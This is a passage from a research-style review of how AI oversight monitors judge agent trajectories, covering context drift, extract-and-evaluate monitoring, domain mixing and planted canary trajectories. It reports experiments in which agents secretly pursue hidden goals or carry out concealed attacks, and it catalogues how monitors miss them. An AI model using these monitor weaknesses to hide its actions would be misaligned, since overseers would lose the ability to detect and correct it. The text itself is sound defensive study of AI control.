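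These gains came from reading related records, not from a longer context in general. The system flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other conversations, but within one conversation the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

Memory also caused a kind of drift in this system. During two months of testing, ambiguous examples stayed in its store of suspicious records for too long and raised the false-alarm rate. Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates and showing the joint reader only the most suspicious records in each group. An operator who adds a memory to a monitor should check whether false alarms rise as the memory fills.

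A monitor that reviews each trajectory separately also can't compare it with the others to see what is normal. Li and Ding note that people judge items together partly because the other items set the standard. Suppose every agent on a project runs the same deployment script with administrator rights. A monitor with twenty such runs in its context would have evidence that this is routine, while one with a fresh context might flag it every time.

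The operator can restore much of this knowledge by describing normal practice in the instructions or by including a few reference trajectories. Two full-length trajectories would add 60,000 tokens to each review, or the equivalent of 6,000 with caching. Fixed examples can also bias a monitor, as Ahmad and colleagues found with a judge that saw mostly acceptances. But the examples would be the same for every trajectory, so the bias wouldn't change from one review to the next.

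### Reminders during a session

A milder remedy is to keep the session and repeat the instructions from time to time. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that instructions at the start of a long session lose influence even though they remain in the context. The coding agent it describes has software that inserts a short reminder when it detects any of eight situations, such as five file reads in a row or an attempt to finish with tasks still open. In early tests, the agent followed reminders more often when they arrived as user messages than as system messages.

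Experiments with conversations also provide some evidence that reminders help. In *Drift No More?* (2025), models gradually drifted from their goal over several turns before this levelled off, and reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced the drift.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared two kinds of reminder for models playing a character. Repeating the whole character description worked for both high-intensity and moderate characters, while asking the model to think back to the description worked only for high-intensity ones. But the difference between the two methods was small and not statistically significant for either type of character.

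Repeating 3,000 tokens of instructions before each 30,000-token trajectory adds only 10% to the new text in a monitor's session, though repeating the full instructions can waste tokens in a coding session with many short steps.

None of these studies tested a monitor. Their models were losing track of instructions, whereas a monitor may remember its instructions perfectly and still give weight to the verdicts in its context. The closest evidence comes from Yao and colleagues' refund experiment, in which telling DeepSeek not to rely on past decisions left most of their influence in place. Reminding a monitor to judge each trajectory on its own might have a similarly limited effect.

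### Extracting the facts before judging

Two other methods split the review of each trajectory between two models. The first reads the full record and picks out what matters, and the second judges only that selection. The second model's context is short and includes other trajectories only if the operator adds them.

Yang and colleagues called their version ledger-based monitoring. The first model acts as a neutral log parser, filling in a ledger of facts such as who was owed money and who was paid. The second model checks the ledger against safety rules and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5. In payment runs of more than 50,000 tokens, an ordinary monitor could hardly distinguish bad runs from clean ones. Using the ledger widened the gap between the average scores of bad and clean runs to more than 1.5 points for most of the four violations.

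All seven models got better at noticing when an agent spent money from a forbidden category. The neutral wording also stopped the refusals that had left some split payments without a verdict. But it sometimes hid the wrongdoing, because a list of three ordinary-looking transfers doesn't show that the agent was splitting up a prohibited one. The second model therefore gave some of these runs low scores. The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, improved little on the more complex violations.

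The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the ordinary monitor. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each violation, specifying what kind of facts the first model should collect, but gave the ordinary monitor a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from the ledger. An operator who doesn't know what the next case of misconduct will look like can't write such a specific prompt.

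The second method, extract-and-evaluate monitoring, needs less advance knowledge. Researchers at Aether, an AI safety group, developed it after noticing that a monitor often quoted incriminating passages but still gave a very low suspicion score. They passed the quotes to a second model, which saw only those and the original task.

The records came from agents that solved a short programming problem while secretly pursuing another goal. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method's detection rate for bad runs was 12.0 percentage points higher than the next-best monitor's. The gain was 18.2 points when the secret goal was subtle, with no gain when it was obvious. Using the stronger GPT-4.1 as the second model raised the overall gain to 27.3 points.

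The method failed when the first model didn't select the revealing passages, because the second model couldn't see the evidence left out. For example, one secret goal was to make the program at least twice as long as necessary, and the only sign of it might be a remark about adding comments for clarity. Aether's researchers also warned that long agent records would be harder to judge, because without the surrounding context the second model might find innocent actions suspicious.

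Longer records did turn out to be harder. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested extract-and-evaluate monitoring on system-administration runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out well-hidden attacks. The six monitors were deliberately weaker than the agent. The researchers classified 1,200 of the monitors' misses:

- in 621, the monitor never noticed the harmful action;
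- in 34, it noticed only part of the attack;
- in 273, it described the harm but accepted an innocent explanation;
- in 272, it recognised the attack but gave too low a score.

Even with a step devoted to finding suspicious actions, the monitor overlooked the attack in about half of the misses. Most of the other misses were errors of judgment, which a shorter context didn't prevent.

Ben-Levi and colleagues then used software to add hints to the records. The hints linked steps that involved the same file, marked security-sensitive commands and pointed out actions the task didn't authorise. They turned 305 of the 1,200 misses into catches. With the hints, monitors rarely overlooked an attack completely, but they still explained many attacks away or scored them too low.

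With the hints in place, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the stronger GPT-5.4-mini in only the second step, judging, brought 91% of the improvement from replacing it in both steps. Replacing it in only the first step, extraction, brought no improvement, probably because the hints left much less to search for.

These methods could also recover some of the evidence that resets lose. In the earlier example, a model could read each of the 20 trajectories in a fresh context and write a 1,000-token ledger without a verdict. A second model could then read all 20 ledgers together, which would add 23,000 tokens, or 3.5%, to the total for separate reviews. The second model might detect that one run created an account and another gave that account administrator rights.

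This combination appears to be untested. The first model must decide which facts to record without knowing what happened in the other runs, so it may leave out a detail that matters only in combination with them. The second model could also drift, or judge agents by comparison with one another, so its joint reading should add flags to those from the separate reviews but never cancel any.

### Errors that a reset leaves in place

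A monitor that is too strict or too lenient in a fresh context will be just as strict or lenient after every reset. In the accumulated-message experiment, two small models were too strict with code they saw alone and became more lenient after a history of correct verdicts. Clearing the context would have made them consistent but might also have made them less accurate.

An operator can correct a constant bias more easily than a changing one. Ben-Levi and colleagues used 620 harmless runs to set each monitor's cut-off so that the monitor would flag 5% of them. If the context is cleared before each review, this cut-off stays valid throughout the session, as long as the agents' work and the monitor don't change. It controls the false-alarm rate but doesn't help a monitor that can't tell bad runs from harmless ones.

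Reviewing each trajectory separately also leaves some random variation. The harshness that affected whole batches in Li and Ding's experiment would affect single trajectories instead. The total number of flags would therefore be steadier, but individual verdicts could still be wrong by chance.

Averaging repeated reviews reduces this kind of error. When Ben-Levi and colleagues ran the judging step five times and averaged the scores, the hit rate rose from 51% to 60% for Qwen3.6-Flash and from 43% to 49% for GPT-5.4-mini, at the same false-alarm rate. Repeating only this step takes fairly little compute, because the second model reads a small part of the record. But all five judgments use the same extracted evidence, so averaging can't recover a harmful action that the first model overlooked.

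## Does mixing trajectories from different domains help?

No published experiment seems to have compared a monitor's verdicts in mixed-domain and single-domain sessions. Indirect evidence suggests that mixing could weaken effects that depend on similarity between cases. But mixing leaves all the earlier verdicts in the monitor's context and provides fewer examples of what is normal in each domain. Since separate reviews are cheaper for full-length trajectories and avoid these effects, mixing is worth considering only when an operator has to review several trajectories in one session anyway.

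### What mixing would change

Domain interleaving means alternating different kinds of task within a session, for example a coding run, a finance run, a customer-service run and then coding again. The change of subject is meant to keep the monitor from comparing a refund with the database migration before it, and to break up any apparent streak.

If 99% of trajectories in every domain are clean, the monitor will give long runs of "clean" verdicts whatever order the trajectories come in. Interleaving domains can help only if earlier trajectories and verdicts from other domains influence the monitor less than those from the same domain.

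How much mixing fields helps depends on whether Claude reacts to verdicts from other fields. By Li and Ding's estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5, a proposal with a 70% chance of acceptance after three rejections had a 29% chance after three acceptances. If the proposals had rotated through three fields and Claude had reacted only to verdicts from the same field, only the earliest of those three verdicts would have counted, and the chance after three acceptances would have been 63%. If Claude had reacted equally to verdicts from every field, the chance would have stayed at 29%.

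Yao and colleagues' refund experiment gives some reason to think mixing domains might help, because less similar past cases had less influence on DeepSeek. But those less similar cases were the only past cases in the prompt. In an interleaved session, the earlier trajectories from the current domain are still in the context, just further back.

Interleaving is easy to confuse with random order and with balance. Random order also mixes domains, but less thoroughly. If 50 trajectories from each of three domains were shuffled, about a third of adjacent pairs would still share a domain. Balance means mixing good and bad cases, whatever their domain.

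### Similar cases and breaks in human work

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that asylum judges leaned away from their last decision more strongly when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time. One measure of similarity was whether both applicants had come forward voluntarily or both had applied only after the authorities caught them.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue compare the effect of time with an experiment by Gold and Hester (2008), in which people were less prone to the gambler's fallacy when the coin had time to "rest" between flips.

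Breaks also help people who watch for rare signals, but part of that benefit probably comes from recovery, which a monitor doesn't need. For a monitor, a context reset is closer to a break than a change of domain is, because the context keeps growing when only the domain changes.

### An ordering test on three small models

chutapp recommends mixing items with different expected verdicts when fresh contexts are impractical. The recommendation rests on the follow-up mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B judged 21 items in one conversation. Besides the sorted order, which ran from clearly good to clearly bad items, chutapp tested one in which items with expected "yes" and "no" answers alternated. Each model judged code, comments and meals in separate conversations, ten times in each order.

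A judge with no memory could have produced the rise in "no" answers in the sorted order, so the rise isn't evidence of drift. chutapp found no significant trend in the alternating order and concluded that alternation had prevented one. But alternation also removes the trend from the items themselves, so a judge with no memory would have shown no trend either.

Comparing the answers with those given in fresh contexts is more informative, and by this measure the alternating order did worse. Its average shift was 0.46 standard deviations (a score of −0.116, or about 12 percentage points). The sorted order's average shift was 0.07 standard deviations, which was not significant. chutapp describes the larger shift as a move towards "no", though its direction is as uncertain as in the main experiment.

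This doesn't show that sorting is safer, because the sorted order could have shifted early answers one way and later answers the other, leaving an average shift near zero. But the test doesn't support the idea that alternation protects a judge. It also didn't directly test the effect of mixing domains, because no conversation contained more than one domain.

### Unrelated questions in a row

The experiment closest to domain interleaving measured behaviours other than monitoring. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has just refused a question, given a false answer or agreed with a user's opinion is likely to do the same on the next question. They placed similar questions next to each other, then repeated the test with the same questions in random order.

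The persistence measure adds the probability that a behaviour occurs again after occurring in the previous answer to the probability that it stays absent after being absent. The sum is 1 if the next answer doesn't depend on the last. When neighbouring questions were similar, three open models averaged 1.31 across six datasets, with the highest values, almost 1.6, for refusal. Shuffling the questions removed most of this persistence.

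This is weaker evidence for mixing than it first appears, because similar questions tend to get similar answers even from a model with no memory. A model that refuses every question about weapons and answers every question about cooking would produce long runs of refusals and of answers when the questions are grouped by topic, but not when they are mixed.

Simhi and colleagues partly checked for this in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by comparing its answers to the same question after different earlier behaviour. Their two probabilities add up to between 1.03 and 1.20, depending on the dataset. This suggests that some persistence is real, but that much of the 1.31 may come from the similarity of the questions. They did not repeat this check with shuffled questions, so it is unclear how much of the real persistence shuffling removes.

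Each set of shuffled questions also came from a single dataset, so trivia questions still followed other trivia questions. A monitor that moves from code to finance changes subject more than that, but its task and possible answers stay the same.

### Earlier text without verdicts

A control experiment by chutapp replaced the earlier verdicts with material unrelated to judging. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B reviewed 21 pieces of code after 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. The experiment compared these reviews with reviews made after 50 earlier code reviews, half of them "yes" and half "no".

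| Model | Average score after 50 code reviews | Average score after 50 factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.18 |

chutapp describes the shift as roughly four times smaller for Nano and 2.5 times smaller for Llama, although the rounded averages for Nano differ by a factor of six. Nano's remaining shift was too small to distinguish from zero, while Llama's was not.

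It is unclear whether the shift was smaller because the factual questions were about another subject or because they contained no verdicts. Interleaving domains changes the subject, but each trajectory still receives a verdict. If the absence of verdicts made the difference, a customer-service trajectory marked "clean" would affect the next coding verdict about as much as a coding trajectory marked "clean" would.

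A test with the same materials could distinguish between the two explanations by placing 50 verdicts on meals before a piece of code. This would change the subject matter but keep the task of judging. chutapp reports no such test.

### Balanced orders

A monitor's operator can't alternate good and bad trajectories, because the review is meant to find out which are bad. There are also too few bad ones. Balancing a session of 198 clean trajectories and 2 bad ones would take another 196 known bad cases, and these would teach the monitor that misconduct is common.

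An operator could instead use scores from a cheaper monitor to spread the suspicious-looking trajectories through the session. This would avoid clusters of flags, but the session would still be nearly all clean. Even a balanced session might not help much, since evenly split histories shifted chutapp's judges almost as much as histories that were 90% "no".

Researchers can balance the order without knowing any verdicts. The usual method is a Williams square, a set of orders in which every item appears once in each position and follows every other item equally often. This one has four domains:

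| Session | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | Finance | Research | Customer service |
| 2 | Finance | Customer service | Coding | Research |
| 3 | Customer service | Research | Finance | Coding |
| 4 | Research | Coding | Customer service | Finance |

Across the four sessions, coding appears once in each position and follows each of the other domains exactly once. If the monitor is stricter after finance, that strictness affects all the other domains equally on average, but it is still present within each session.

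Li and Ding proved that a Williams square gives each item the same expected acceptance rate as random shuffling when the judge reacts only to its previous verdict. The square can only reduce the random variation around that rate. In simulations of finding the best of six items, using the square raised the success rate by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points for a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5. Li and Ding detected no gain for a judge modelled on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts depended less on position.

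The benefit also shrinks as the number of items grows, while the number of verdicts required rises quickly. Balancing 200 individual trajectories would take 200 sessions and 40,000 verdicts, but the operator needs only one verdict per trajectory. A Williams square is therefore more useful for an experiment on domain order than for daily monitoring.

Rotating domains within ordinary sessions has a similar benefit and takes fewer resources. If customer-service trajectories always came last, the monitor would always judge them with the longest context. Rotation spreads any loss of sensitivity across the domains but doesn't reduce the total loss.

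### What a change of task can cost

Changing the task in the middle of a conversation can make a model less accurate. *LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024), an early study, gave four models a question after six examples of a different task. All four were less accurate on abstract algebra after news summaries than with no history, by 8% for GPT-4 and 23% for Mistral 7B. But the estimates were noisy, and some switches improved accuracy, with Mistral doing 12% better at algebra after judging film reviews. When the models switched to judging film reviews, accuracy changed by at most 3% in all but one case.

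These models are very old, and the researchers could not predict which switches would hurt performance. The drop in performance was only weakly related to how different the two tasks were, so an operator couldn't assume that coding and finance interfere with each other less than coding and customer service do.

*Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) is closer to the choice between single-domain and mixed sessions, because it compared a history from another task with an equally long history from the same task. GPT-4.1-mini and three open models generally did worse after the switch. The largest losses came when a question about an image followed text-only examples, which wouldn't happen in a session of text records. But switching between text tasks could also lower accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions was 15.7% lower after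 three film reviews than after three questions of the same kind.

The answer format mattered for some models. With five earlier examples, GPT-4.1-mini lost 18.5% on average when the switch also changed the format and 11.9% when it didn't. Changing the kind of reasoning caused no clear extra loss. A monitor's operator can avoid changing the format by using the same question and verdict format in every domain.

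Part of the loss in this study must come from missing good examples rather than from interference, because all the same-task examples had correct answers. Mixed sessions would have the same problem. A session of 45 full-length trajectories split evenly across three domains contains only 15 from each, so the monitor sees fewer ordinary deployments before it judges an unusual one. Comparing similar cases can bias a monitor, but it also helps the monitor learn what is normal, and mixing domains weakens both effects.

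### Unrelated text still has an effect

Models can also fail to set aside earlier material that no longer applies. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models at each turn whether the user had changed the topic and which earlier turns were still relevant. Topic changes were harder to detect late in the conversation, though the performance of reasoning models declined more slowly than that of the others.

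Some models recognised that the topic had changed but still listed earlier turns as relevant. In joined conversations between people with assigned personas, OpenAI's o3 did this at 31% of topic changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 11%. A phrase announcing the new topic reduced these figures to 18% and 5%. A monitor might similarly apply a finance rule about approving payments to a customer-service refund. A clear heading on each trajectory, with the rules for its domain, should help, but the study tested older models and did not measure how the mistake affected later answers.

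Even text with no meaning can change a model's answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from standard benchmarks. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points on average, but by 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The newer GPT-5.5's average accuracy hardly changed, but it fell by 10 points on the worst-affected tenth. These figures account for random variation between answers.

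Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random tokens, web pages and 20 earlier questions with answers. The earlier questions changed its accuracy on individual questions most, perhaps because they looked most like the task. A little reasoning before answering greatly reduced the instability caused by made-up words but did not remove it.

Because of this instability, a monitor's overall hit rate could stay the same in a mixed session while its verdicts on particular trajectories changed. Single-domain sessions would be affected too, so this isn't a reason to prefer them. The most affected questions also differed between models, so testing one monitor wouldn't identify the vulnerable trajectories for another.

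### How to test it

Researchers could test interleaving on a monitor by showing it the same 150 trajectories, 50 from each of three domains, either in blocks by domain or in rotation. The test trajectory would again come last. In the blocked order, the last block should sometimes come from the test trajectory's domain and sometimes from another, to separate the effect of the most recent domain from the effect of rotation.

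A third version of the history should contain 150 trajectories from the test trajectory's own domain and be about as long in total as the mixed versions. If the monitor did better after this history than after either mixed one, the extra examples of normal conduct would help more than any protection that mixing provides. In that case, an operator who needs sessions should run a separate one for each domain.

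## Do planted test trajectories reveal or prevent drift?

Planted test trajectories can reveal drift if the operator uses enough of them and also gives the monitor the same tests in fresh contexts. It is much less clear that they prevent drift. The evidence on prevention comes from studies of people, who find more rare targets when researchers plant extra ones but often raise more false alarms too.

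A canary is a trajectory with a known correct verdict, planted in the stream to test the monitor. Canaries may also change how readily the monitor flags trajectories by making misconduct seem less rare. If they do, their results no longer show how the monitor would behave without them.

### Planted targets for human inspectors

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues planted extra targets in a simulated baggage search. After training on 300 images, half of which contained a target, people searched 1,000 images at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images at 50% prevalence, with feedback, which added 200 planted targets to the 20 real ones.

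With these bursts, people missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%, but they raised more false alarms and their sensitivity stayed about the same. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), bursts were the only one of the study's seven remedies that raised detection. In later studies, bursts also loosened the criterion of cervical-cancer screeners and airport baggage screeners, and their sensitivity improved. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts raise sensitivity only in tasks where low prevalence had reduced it.

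The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. In another of the 2007 tests, people found a rare tool more often when a different tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested planted targets scattered through the search. In the first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the displays contained one. Some students also saw 50 extra displays at random points, each with a target and followed by feedback. The others saw 50 extra displays in a single burst, half of them with a target. Both arrangements raised the hit rate for real targets compared with a block without extra displays, and false alarms hardly changed.

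The next experiment had two possible targets, a T and an O, and varied how often each appeared in the extra displays. The more often a target appeared there, the more its hit rate improved, and the hit rate for a target that never appeared there did not improve.

In a third experiment, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 people. The hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently planted target, but they didn't inspect more shapes before giving up.

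Becker and colleagues think the planted targets improved sensitivity, because hits rose and false alarms didn't, but false alarms were too rare to calculate d′ or the criterion. In a fourth experiment, the hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. A looser criterion could cause that rise while raising the false alarm rate from, say, 1% to about 1.5%, which is less than one extra false alarm per person. The eye movements are better evidence that people searched more effectively.

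### Whether people need feedback

The fourth experiment also tested whether the benefit depends on feedback. It had 81 participants. One letter appeared in 80% of the planted displays and the other in 20%. The planted displays raised the overall hit rate by a similar amount with and without feedback, but they raised the hit rate for the less common letter only with feedback.

This is hard to reconcile with *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), in which 803 people judged images of skin lesions in blocks of 80, with melanoma in either 20% or 50% of images. Only blocks with feedback changed people's criterion in the next block.

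The two results may differ because someone who finds a T knows it is a T, but someone who calls a mole a melanoma must hear whether they were right before they learn anything about prevalence. If so, a canary could change a monitor's expectations without feedback only when the misconduct in it is blatant.

The findings also conflict on how long the effect lasts. Chen and Howe cite earlier evidence that it fades within a few dozen images. Wolfe found that it was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first half, and that the delay between blocks had no significant effect.

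Feedback on every answer doesn't help. Caruso and colleagues found that it makes people less willing to report targets when targets are rare, and *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, doesn't support feedback as a remedy either. Bursts of frequent targets have the opposite effect because people get feedback only during the bursts, and so come to expect more targets.

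False feedback creates the same expectation more directly. In the mammogram experiment by Kunar and colleagues, the false feedback that loosened volunteers' criterion also made them take longer to decide that an image was clear, even though they reported less motivation than the other groups. Peltier and Becker describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told people that 20% of their correct "absent" answers were misses. Hits and false alarms both rose.

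### Catch trials and airport X-rays

In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe asked whether a single reader could do better with the same workload if planted tumours filled the time saved by reading each image only once. They used volunteers and artificial images, 4% of which contained real targets. The single readers also saw planted targets, called catch trials, which raised the overall share of images with a target to 44%. These readers knew about the catch trials and received feedback only on those.

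In the first experiment, hits and false alarms both probably rose compared with double reading. The evidence for better sensitivity was weak, with odds of about 3 to 1 in favour. In the second experiment, with images more like real tumours, hits and false alarms both rose and sensitivity stayed about the same. Chen and Howe therefore don't recommend a clinical trial. Only 14 people served as first readers in each experiment, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

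Operators of AI monitors have a similar choice between planting test trajectories and reviewing real ones more than once. In the experiment by Ben-Levi and colleagues, averaging five judgments of the same evidence raised the hit rate without raising the false-alarm rate, a better result than catch trials achieved.

Airports already plant test targets in routine baggage screening. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback afterwards. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it. Airports use the hit rate on these images to decide which screeners need more training.

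Becker and colleagues report that earlier research found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted the system than at those that hadn't. The airports may have differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the planted images. Screeners also said that the system made the work more engaging, but this benefit doesn't apply to an AI monitor.

### What could carry over to a monitor

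No published experiment seems to have planted test trajectories, or canaries, in a monitor's session to prevent drift. The effect most likely to carry over to AI monitors is that canaries change how common the monitor expects bad trajectories to be. Suppose that bad canaries make up 5% of a session and that 1% of the real trajectories are bad. About 6% of the trajectories the monitor sees are then bad (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01).

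If the monitor in the running example treated the canaries as ordinary traffic and adjusted its criterion accordingly, its hit rate would rise from 80% to 94%. Its false-alarm rate would also rise, from 5% to 18%, so 200 real trajectories would produce about 36 false alarms instead of 10.

Researchers plant targets for people to find partly because nobody can set a person's criterion directly. An operator can lower an AI monitor's cut-off directly, which has the same effect of reducing misses but increasing false alarms. Planted test trajectories would be better than a lower cut-off only if they kept the monitor's criterion steady during a session or improved its sensitivity.

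Canaries might improve sensitivity by serving as better examples of misconduct than the monitor's own flags, most of which are false alarms. Telling the monitor after each canary whether its verdict was correct would add reliable examples to the context. But the operator can put the same examples in the instructions, which also works when the monitor reviews each trajectory separately. If monitors respond like the people in the T-and-O experiment, examples of one kind of misconduct won't help them detect other kinds.

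A missed canary could do harm if the monitor gets no feedback, because its context would then contain a bad trajectory with the verdict "clean", which it might follow in later cases. With an 80% hit rate, the monitor would give this wrong verdict to one bad canary in five.

A planted test trajectory can also affect the monitor's verdict on the next real one. If the monitor tended to shift away from its previous verdict, as Li and Ding's judges did, it would be slightly more lenient after each planted trajectory it caught.

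### Synthetic attacks

OpenAI and Anthropic test their offline monitors by checking whether the monitors flag transcripts of synthetic attacks. GovAI argues that the two companies don't publish enough for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works overall.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts, and they discard most of those flagged by the prompt-reading monitor. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters pass on 60% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they see. The company would then act on only about 43% of the attacks.

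OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if the employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

GovAI recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. It also asks that synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones. A company that reviewed many trajectories in one session would also need to report the hit rate at different positions in the session.

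### A running test with fixed examples

The number of flags can change because the agents changed or because the monitor did. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to tell which, designed for companies that use one language model to grade another's answers. If the grades fall, either the answers have become worse or the grading model has become harsher, perhaps after an unannounced update.

The method uses anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already scored. The product never touches these items, so if the judge begins to score them differently, the judge must have changed. The procedure has four steps:

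1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor. The average gap between its scores and the human scores becomes the baseline.
2. During monitoring, the software picks a random anchor at regular intervals, such as every fifth item, and the current judge scores it again in a separate call.
3. A running test compares the new gap with the baseline.
4. If the test finds strong enough evidence of a change, it raises an alarm about the judge.

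The running test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a wealth of 1. With scores between 0 and 1, Li rescales each gap to g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2 and calls the rescaled baseline q. To look for a harsher judge, each new anchor multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet. The software may base λ only on earlier results and must keep it small enough that the wealth can't become negative. A second bet with the sign reversed looks for a more lenient judge.

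If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the wealth doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth in such a fair game ever reaches B is at most 1/B. An alarm set at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of going off falsely, no matter how often someone checks the wealth.

For a monitor, bad canaries could replace anchors. Suppose the baseline hit rate is 80%, and let x be 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss. With λ = 1.25, each canary multiplies the wealth by 1 + 1.25(0.8 − x), which is 0.75 after a catch and 2 after a miss. At an 80% hit rate, the average factor is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the hit rate fell to 60%, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 30 canaries.

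### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on two sets of human-scored texts, one of assistant replies and one of summaries. Li simulated 60 streams per condition, each with 1,200 items and a change after the first 300. To test a real version update, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most measures.

With 200 anchors and one of them scored at every fifth position, the test detected the update in all 60 streams of replies and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. The median delay for the replies was about 500 positions, or 100 anchor scorings. With 50 anchors and one scored at every twentieth position, the test detected the update in 4 of the 60 streams of each type.

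A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, because it made the product appear to get worse. A separate alarm for the product's quality could go off before the anchors revealed the judge's change. Li therefore used a grace period, so the method still blamed the judge if the anchors raised an alarm up to 300 positions after the quality alarm. With this rule, the method correctly blamed the judge in 110 of 120 streams of replies and all 120 streams of summaries. Half of these streams also contained a real fall in quality, which the rule isn't designed to report separately.

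The anchor test raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 unchanged streams, or 3%. Li compared it with what the paper calls the industry's default, a test on a rolling window of recent results that is repeated at the 5% level after every new observation. The rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams of replies and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries. Each check is meant to have only a 5% chance of a false alarm, but a stream can include up to 240 checks.

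An older method that set its threshold using extra unchanged streams kept false alarms on the replies to 8%, but it detected the version update in only 8% of the streams that contained it.

### Using anchors inside a session

Li built the method to detect changes in a judge's model or prompt. The judge scores each anchor in a separate call, so the anchors can't reveal drift caused by earlier trajectories in a session. To measure that drift, an operator would have to place the anchors inside sessions as canaries and also run them in fresh contexts. Comparing the two sets of results would help locate the cause.

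| Hit rate in fresh contexts | Hit rate late in sessions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The monitor is stable on these cases |
| Steady | Changes | Something in the session's context affects the monitor |
| Changes | Changes by the same amount | The model or its instructions have changed |
| Changes | Changes by a different amount | Probably both |

Li's software can pick the same anchor repeatedly, but the operator would need to use each canary only once per session. Otherwise, the monitor would see its earlier verdict on that canary and might repeat it.

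Canaries from the same session also shouldn't count as separate bets. If a session makes the monitor unusually lenient, one miss makes another more likely, and the bets are no longer fair even if the average hit rate is still 80%. Using one late canary per session avoids this problem, and detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 60% would then take about 30 sessions.

An operator can also keep canaries from influencing the session by copying the context at any point, adding a canary to the copy, recording the verdict and discarding the copy. With the caching prices and trajectory lengths assumed earlier, testing a canary at position 20 costs the equivalent of 87,000 tokens, or about 2.6 separate reviews. This method measures drift but doesn't prevent it, because the monitor that reviews the real trajectories never sees the canary.

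### How many canaries an operator needs

A perfect score on a few canaries proves little. If the true hit rate is h, the chance of catching all n bad canaries is hⁿ. The lowest hit rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

h = 0.05^(1/n)

If the monitor catches 20 canaries out of 20, h is 0.86, so the result shows only that the hit rate is above 86%. To show that it is above 95%, the operator needs 59 canaries with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

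In a session of 200 trajectories where 5% are canaries and half of those canaries are bad, only 1.25 bad canaries on average fall in the last 50 positions. Collecting 59 of them would take about 47 sessions, and more sessions would be needed if verdicts within a session tend to go the same way.

Airports have the same difficulty with individual screeners. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data until the sample is large enough for statistical analysis, and accounting for how hard each threat is to see, since a screener who gets easy images will look better than one who gets hard ones. For the same reason, an operator should use the same canaries early and late in sessions.

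Clean canaries are necessary too, because a monitor that flags everything catches every bad canary. An operator needs 59 clean canaries without a flag to show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Including clean canaries also limits the rise in the apparent prevalence of bad trajectories. If canaries make up 5% of the trajectories and half of them are clean, the apparent prevalence rises only to about 3.5%.

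Canaries can't measure how well the monitor catches misconduct that nobody thought to include in them. To measure that, people have to read some of the trajectories the monitor passed. In the running example, a reviewer would have to read about 470 of these to find one miss.

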